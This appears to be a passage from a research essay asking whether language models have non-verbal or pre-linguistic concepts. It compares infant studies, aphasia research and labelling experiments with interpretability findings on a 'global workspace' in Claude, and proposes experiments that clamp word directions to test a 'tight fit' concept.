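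*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* predicts that a language model that can also generate images could develop a visual part of its workspace (the set of representations it uses for reports and flexible reasoning), because its output would no longer be limited to words. Models like Qwen3-VL can't be used to test this because they take images as input but output only text.

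No one seems to have published a direct test of whether image models have a visual workspace. Murphy and Brostow rotated word vectors from language models into the part of SDXL, an image generator, that encodes the written prompt. In one case, SDXL drew a fish when the prompt asked for a wardrobe. Across 60 pairs of objects, the new object appeared in 55 per cent of the pictures. But this intervention has much the same effect as editing the prompt, and it doesn't show whether SDXL has a workspace, visual or otherwise. Huang and Wang studied a workspace in models that take pictures as input, but they read it through the text vocabulary, so they would have had difficulty detecting visual content that has no name.

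A proper test needs one model that produces both text and images. Researchers could compute J-lens vectors for its image outputs as well as for its words. The method produces a vector for every output by design, so they would also have to show that the model uses the image vectors in a task where it generates no images. For example, the model might read a description of several objects on a table and say which would be hidden from someone sitting on the far side. If swapping two image vectors changed the answer to the one that fits the new layout, and swapping the matching word vectors did not, the model would be reasoning with something visual. Running the same task on a version trained without image generation would show whether learning to generate images had made the difference.

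## What test results would show about non-verbal and pre-linguistic representation

Psychologists ask the same question about people, and they can study two groups that have no close counterpart among text-trained models. They can test whether a concept can come before language by studying infants who can't yet speak, and whether people still need words to think once they have learned them by studying adults who have lost language.

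### Infants who notice what English ignores

The Korean verb *kkita* describes fitting one object tightly into or onto another. English speakers choose between "in" and "on" regardless of how tight the fit is. In *Conceptual precursors to language*, Hespos and Spelke (2004) tested whether five-month-olds growing up with English distinguish tight fits from loose ones.

Infants of that age can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look. According to HealthDay's *Babies Do See World Differently Than Adults* (2004), the infants looked longer when the fit changed between tight and loose. Adult Korean speakers also detected the distinction, but adult English speakers did not. Hespos and Spelke compare this with speech sounds. Young infants can hear most of the contrasts that any language uses, but during their first year they become less sensitive to those their own language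 doesn't use. They conclude that children attach words to distinctions they already make.

A longer look shows only that an infant detects the change, much as a successful probe shows only that information is present. Other experiments described in the Harvard Gazette (2004) show that infants also use the fit between an object and its container to predict how the container will behave when someone moves the object.

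Two points weaken the claim that infants have the adult Korean concept, untouched by language, though neither explains away the infants' response. First, five-month-olds don't speak, but they have heard a lot of speech, and it may already affect how they group objects. *Infants’ advances in speech perception shape their earliest links* starts from such a link and examines whether German, whose rhythm is similar to that of English, helps English-learning infants of three to four months categorize objects more than Cantonese does. Second, the infants' distinction may also differ from the one in the Korean verb. Chang, Choi and Ko (2015), in *Why loose rings can be tight*, point to linguistic research suggesting that Korean speakers choose fit words partly by the kind of object involved.

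### Thinking after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review cases of people with aphasia who had severe difficulty with both words and grammar. Some could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, work out what another person believed and find their way around. Some could also judge the meaning of objects and events, so they had kept the concepts although they could no longer put them into words.

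Brain imaging suggests that some thinking doesn't depend on words. A network of areas in the left hemisphere responds to language whether people hear it, read it or see it signed, and it is sensitive to word meanings as well as grammar. These areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, though they should be active if people did arithmetic in words. They are also largely inactive when people reason logically, read computer code or judge the meaning of objects and events.

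Adults with aphasia spent years learning about the world through language before they lost it, so their abilities don't show that people could acquire the same concepts without language. Some deaf children with hearing parents provide better evidence because they spend years with little or no access to speech or sign. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, people with this history can still learn mathematics and reason about relations and causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

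### The case that labels shape concepts

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children turn speech with others into a tool for thinking. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that language lets people combine information from separate mental systems. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that some people with severe aphasia can still do this, so language can't be necessary for it, at least in adults.

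In *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition*, Lupyan (2012) makes the weaker claim, which is harder to refute, that labels change how people use concepts even when people could manage without them. In one experiment, first published in *Language is not Just for Talking*, people learned which of 16 cartoon aliens to approach and which to avoid. After each answer, some of them also saw or heard a nonsense name, "leebish" or "grecious", which told them nothing new. Those who did learned much faster than the others. An equally redundant cue about where the alien lived didn't help. Both groups learned the categories in the end, so the names weren't necessary.

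Another of Lupyan's experiments compared a word with its definition. All 18 people he asked defined a triangle as a three-sided figure. When the cue was "triangle", people recognized isosceles triangles faster than scalene ones (three unequal sides). When the cue was "three sides", they were equally fast with both. Unlike the description, the word seems to evoke a typical triangle. In the decomposition used earlier for languages, this difference is part of the interaction.

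The main dispute is over whether such effects reach perception itself. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers take longer to tell two blues apart when both have the same name. The delay disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time. The psychologist Lila Gleitman took this as evidence that the underlying perception is the same for everyone. Lupyan replies that the name becomes active while a person looks at a colour and feeds back into perception, and that the verbal task stops this feedback by occupying the language system. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Language and cognition revisited*, found that labels altered processing after the sensory stage, which counts against Lupyan's view that labels affect perception itself.

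The findings on aphasia are compatible, though they can look contradictory. Fedorenko and colleagues report that categorization can survive aphasia. Lupyan describes a group of patients who had trouble picking out all the red objects, though they did about as well as other people at picking out things found in a laundry room. The patients who were worst at naming pictures tended to have the most trouble. One person with aphasia who can categorize is enough to show that language isn't necessary, and a group that does worse on average can still show that it helps. Lupyan doesn't claim that categorizing requires naming.

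Labels may help by compressing information. A person can replace a picture of nine objects with the word "nine", which is easier to remember. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the numeral "9" would do just as well, and that mathematics doesn't engage the brain's language areas. A concept may therefore need a symbol without needing a word. Watumull disagrees with them in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* and maintains that language creates thoughts, but he argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, not new experiments.

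### Why the argument from infants doesn't transfer

A model trained only on text has no pre-linguistic period like an infant's first five months. Its weights start as random numbers, and all its learning comes from text. A copy saved early in training may not yet have the concept of a tight fit, but everything it has learned came from tokens. Removing the word "spider" from the training text would test whether a model can learn about spiders without that word, but it would still learn from descriptions in other words.

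Claude's count of line width is therefore non-verbal but not pre-linguistic. A concept could also be pre-linguistic in origin and verbal in format. For example, a system might learn from pictures to distinguish spiders from ants, then come to represent the difference along the directions for the two words.

The argument from aphasia applies better to models, because researchers can delete word directions from a model and see which abilities survive. But brain damage can spare reasoning because the brain's language areas are largely separate from the areas that support reasoning, whereas in a model the same units carry the word directions and everything else. An ability may also survive because the deletion was incomplete, as may have happened when researchers deleted word directions in Qwen.

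### Reportable content need not consist of words

The invited commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compare the Claude results with human thought. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialized systems at once. One of these systems produces speech, so people can report what is in the workspace.

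In this theory, people can report a thought because it is widely available, not because it is stored in words. The theory also applies to other animals. Similarly, the word directions in Claude might identify widely available content without being the format Claude holds it in.

Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the content of the J-space is discrete, since a few directions are strongly active while most are not. They relate this to their view that human thought relies on a symbolic code that serves mathematics and music as well as language. Such a code would not be verbal. They also question the estimate of 25 active concepts, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. Later analyses by the Claude researchers found only about six coherent ideas in total, typically one or two per layer.

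In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, go further in questioning whether tokens are the right units. They imagine a true workspace that the J-space only approximates. This workspace might have a single representation of a dog where the vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "DOG" and "chien", another for a sheepdog, and different ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

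Butlin and colleagues are also more cautious about the workspace itself than Dehaene and Naccache, who see close parallels with the human one but list many differences, including the lack of a body and of lasting memories of events. Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations but aren't convinced that these form a unified whole. The J-lens selects directions that affect later output, so it may group together representations that have little else in common. Their doubt about tokens matters most here, because holding the word directions fixed may leave some of the workspace free to change.

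### Systems with a stage before language

Some artificial systems learn before they encounter language. The image encoder DINOv2 is one, so any distinction it makes before researchers connect it to a language model can't come from captions. The test has to take place at that stage, because a connector trained on captions could contribute to the result.

Researchers could follow Hespos and Spelke closely by training an encoder on silent, uncaptioned videos of objects going into and onto other objects. People would still choose what to film, but the encoder would get no verbal labels for the types of fit. Researchers would then test whether it distinguishes tight from loose fits for unfamiliar objects, and whether it uses the difference to predict what happens when a container moves. Next, they would connect one copy to a language model using English captions and another using Korean captions,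 and continue training the encoders. If only the English copy lost the distinction, it would resemble the English-speaking adults.

Systems trained on games, such as Othello-GPT, are less clear cases, because people invented the symbols that record the moves. The same is true of a language model that Dehaene and Naccache mention, which learned only from written chess moves but represents the board and estimates a player's rating.

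### A test for one concept

Tight fit is also a good concept to test in a text-trained model. Korean has a verb for it, English can express it in a phrase, and it has consequences that a model can predict without naming it. If someone turns a jar upside down, a loose lid falls off and a tight one stays on.

Researchers could vary the label by training small models on three versions of the same stories. One version uses the same invented verb for every tight fit, another changes the verb at random from story to story, and the last uses one neutral verb for both tight and loose fits. All three describe how much force someone used and what happened afterwards. The test uses invented objects ("Ana had to push the dorp into the blick, then turned the blick over") so that a model can't rely on having read that corks stay in bottles.

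The other steps can use an existing multilingual model, preferably one that also accepts pictures. To move the concept between forms, as in the cross-language patching described earlier, researchers would compute

*d* = average activation for tight fits − average activation for loose fits

from English descriptions and Korean sentences, then add *d* to the activations for a picture of a loose fit. The model should now predict that the object stays in place.

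Next they would hold the vocabulary directions fixed. Let the columns of *V* be the J-lens vectors for "tight", "snug", "loose" and similar words, with template-lens vectors for longer expressions. The difference *d* then splits into

*d*(word) = *VV*⁺*d* and *d*(rest) = *d* − *VV*⁺*d*.

The researchers add only *d*(rest). At that layer and each later one, using that layer's own *V*, they reset the word amounts to a neutral value *c*₀, halfway between the averages for tight and loose fits:

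*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*₀ − *V*⁺*h*).

If the vectors in *V* are independent, *V*⁺*h*′ equals *c*₀, so the amounts of the listed words no longer indicate which kind of fit it is. The J-space clamping in Claude kept the original word at full strength, and using a neutral value avoids that problem.

The list can't include the whole vocabulary. There are more J-lens vectors than activation dimensions, so holding all of them fixed could leave nothing to change. Researchers should instead lengthen the list in steps and compare each list with the same number of random directions.

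The result can be a single number:

share retained = effect of *d*(rest) with the words neutral / effect of the whole *d*,

where the effect is the change in the log odds of "stays" over "falls". If *d* raises the log odds by 4 and *d*(rest) raises them by 3, the share is 0.75. The researchers would calculate the same share for a question about the name, with "tight" and "loose" as options A and B so that the model doesn't have to produce either word. This resembles the language tests in the aphasia studies, which confirmed that patients really had lost the ability in question.

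In the control tests, a random vector of the same length as *d* should have little effect, and *d* should not change answers about the object's colour. The control for the image encoder is the same network with random weights.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models without a stable label predict as well as those with one | A model can learn the concept without its own word | Whether the model builds it from other words |
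| All the models succeed, but those with a stable label need fewer examples | Labels help learning, as they did with the aliens | Whether the trained model still uses the label |
| *d* works in a new form, and the share retained is near 0 | The forms share a representation that acts through the word directions | Whether the concept has its own direction close to those of the words |
| The share retained is near 1 for predicting and near 0 for naming | A non-verbal format guides the prediction | Whether unlisted words contribute. The origin is still text |
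| The share retained is near 1 for both | The model needs the listed directions for neither task | Whether the list missed the words that matter |
| *d* has no effect in a new form | No shared direction at the layers tested | Whether the code is nonlinear or lies in other layers |
| A random vector works as well as *d* | Nothing specific to fit | Whether the model has the concept at all |
| An encoder separates and uses tight and loose fits before any captions | The distinction has a pre-linguistic origin | Whether a connected language model uses it, and in what format |

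To show that a concept is both pre-linguistic and non-verbal, researchers would need two of these results from one system. The encoder would have to make the distinction before it is trained on any captions, and the connected language model would have to still use the distinction when the word directions are neutral. Researchers would also have to show that the language model gets the distinction from the encoder, since it could have learned about tight fits from text. If it does get it from the encoder, deleting the distinction from the encoder's output should make the predictions fail for pictures but not for written descriptions.
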